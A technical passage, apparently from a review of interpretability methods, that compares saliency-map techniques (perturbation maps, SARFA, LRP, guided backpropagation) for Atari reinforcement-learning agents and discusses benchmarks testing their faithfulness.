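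The blur affects only the newest frame, and the agent's LSTM still holds information from earlier frames. Another possible explanation for the barely salient ball in the Pong map is therefore that the agent remembered where the ball was and how it was moving. To study memory directly, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's state by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

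They also inferred from the Pong maps that the agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. We could test this by changing how the opponent moves. The computer's paddle tends to follow the ball, so an agent could use the paddle as a shortcut for reading the ball's height. A guided map that highlights both would not show which one the agent uses, because input recovery could highlight both either way. If we froze the opponent's paddle and left the ball alone, an agent that relied on the paddle should start missing shots.

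### A shortcut planted on purpose

In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what some agents relied on. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode an expert agent's most likely move, then trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents received random hints. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

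The perturbation maps differed clearly between the two groups of agents in all three games tested. Agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels, while the control agents depended on objects in the game. This is stronger evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because both groups saw hint pixels, and a method that only marked conspicuous shapes would have highlighted them for both.

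The maps also helped people judge which agent was more robust. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout. The share who chose the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them.

The same experiment would be a good test of guided backpropagation. A filter that detects a small ball may also respond to a hint pixel, so a control agent may have to learn to ignore the hint in later layers. A guided map that still highlighted the useless hints for this agent would suggest that those layers have little influence on the map. If the map highlighted hints only for agents that used them, it would pass a test that an edge detector fails.

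### Effects on one action

Because the score used by Greydanus and colleagues covers all the logits, it can rise without any change in the agent's preference between actions. Puri and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, called SARFA, which Huber and colleagues describe for Q-values. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities *P* with a softmax and measures how much hiding a region lowers the probability of the chosen action *a*:

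$$\Delta p=P(I,a)-P(I',a)$$

The second part checks whether the effect is specific to that action. Let $P_{\text{rem}}$ be the probabilities of the other actions after leaving out *a* and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are identical, compares these probabilities before and after the change:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(I)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(I')\big)},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

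The final score is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, so it is high only when both are high. If hiding a region changes the agent's preferences among the other actions, *K* falls, which lowers the score if it is positive.

The three-pixel agent shows the difference. Its Q-values are −1 for left and −3 for right when all pixels equal 1. Blurring makes no sense with three separate pixels, so the table paints each one black instead:

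| Pixel painted black | Q_left | Q_right | Squared-change score | SARFA for left | Guided map of Q_left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −3 | −7 | 10 | −0.23 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| x₃ (enemy) | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

SARFA gives its highest score to x₂, because painting it black removes the preference for left. Painting x₁ black makes the preference stronger, so x₁ gets a negative score. The enemy raises or lowers both Q-values by the same amount, so SARFA gives it 0, although the squared-change score clearly highlights it.

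The guided map of Q_left also gives the enemy 0, but it does so because clipping removes the negative gradient. It would still give 0 if the enemy lowered only Q_left, even though the enemy would then affect the choice and SARFA would give it a negative score.

### Hidden pixels and unfamiliar frames

Atrey and colleagues' objection to unnatural frames applies to some perturbations more than others. In a game with a black background, a black patch can delete an object cleanly, but a patch that covers half a ghost and part of a wall creates a shape that the game never draws. A grey square adds edges. If the network's output then changes, the cause may be the missing object or a shape that the network never saw in training.

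Input-degradation tests, which score a saliency map by hiding or revealing pixels in order of their saliency, also create unnatural frames. The benchmark by Huber and colleagues shows how much this matters. On 1,000 states from each of four games (Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite), they compared SARFA with four other perturbation methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time.
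- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE averages the output over many random masks.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are visible.

Huber and colleagues revealed pixels instead of hiding them, because hiding pixels is too similar to how these maps are made. They scored the Q-value and the advantage separately, starting from either a black frame or random noise. Higher scores are better. On Pac-Man, changing the colour or type of mask used to make a map could reverse its result:

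| Method | Output measured | Score with black frame | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random ranking of pixels | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black circles | advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random ranking of pixels | advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

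Occlusion with black patches did far better than a random ranking in one test and worse than random in the other. With grey patches, the results were reversed. Blurring, which researchers use partly to avoid depending on a colour, did not solve the problem. A perturbation map therefore measures sensitivity to a particular way of hiding things, and users should choose a mask that suits their question.

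These results came after Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked the ones that scored best among those that took no more than about three seconds per map. Even so, no method did well in every test. For the advantage with noise, a random ranking slightly outscored all the methods in the main comparison on both Frostbite and Space Invaders. The results varied too much between states to show that the random ranking is better, but the methods did not beat chance there.

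They also ran the test that replaces learned weights with random ones. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best methods in earlier studies of image classifiers. LIME's maps stayed similar on the edge-based measure, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the weights, so the patch borders don't move. An edge-based measure can therefore overstate how similar the maps' saliency scores are.

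The benchmark did not include gradient maps or guided backpropagation. If a guided map went through the same test, a good score with black frames would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Ranking pixels by brightness, without using the network, could also score well in a game with a black background, because revealing the brightest pixels first would restore the complete frame as soon as all the non-black pixels were back. A guided map that partly copied the frame could score well for the same reason. The test would need the brightness ranking as a comparison, as well as the random one.

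Few evaluations directly score guided methods on agents. Helmboldt's master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies a deletion test to a double DQN agent in Breakout. The test removes the most salient pixels step by step and tracks how quickly the agent's performance falls. The thesis tests eight methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not guided backpropagation alone. Because Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, its score cannot establish that the guided part is faithful.

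### Following saliency through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines saliency maps with changes to the game. It adds up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, averages it over 50 fixed frames, and repeats this throughout training. Because the frames never change, any shift in the averages must come from the agent's weights.

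They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because its maps are usually sharper and more localised than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. Sharpness helps when adding up scores by object, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. For the Atari agents, they chose the variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions in most layers. Sixt and colleagues proved that later layers lose their influence under rules of this kind, though this may affect a shallow agent less than a deep classifier.

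The findings do not depend on LRP alone, however. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated their main analyses with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues, but they did not try guided backpropagation.

In Breakout, they compared agents trained with four algorithms, ten agents for each. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

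$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A Δ*r* of −1 means the agent lost all its reward, and 0 means its reward did not change. Δ*r* approached −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the four.

The researchers changed both a highlighted object and one with little saliency, so this experiment includes both tests from the start of the section. The new brick colour was unfamiliar to all the agents, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why only two groups failed. But the agents also differed in how they learned, and the comparison has only two algorithms on each side. The result supports using the averages to judge which agents are vulnerable, but it does not show that the map of any single frame is faithful.

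A second experiment used two versions of Pong, each with two balls. In the first version, the second ball earned nothing, while in the other the agent was also rewarded for hitting it. The saliency of the two balls differed between the versions, and in 100 controlled trials the agents most often went for the ball with the higher saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. Agents in the first version still sometimes played the unrewarded ball, which also kept some saliency in their maps.

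This last design would suit guided backpropagation because the balls have the same shape and the swap controls for colour. A map that only reproduced the frame should mark both balls about equally in both versions. If the guided scores instead matched the agents' choices, the next step would be to randomise the later layers, as in the proposed test with coins and gems.
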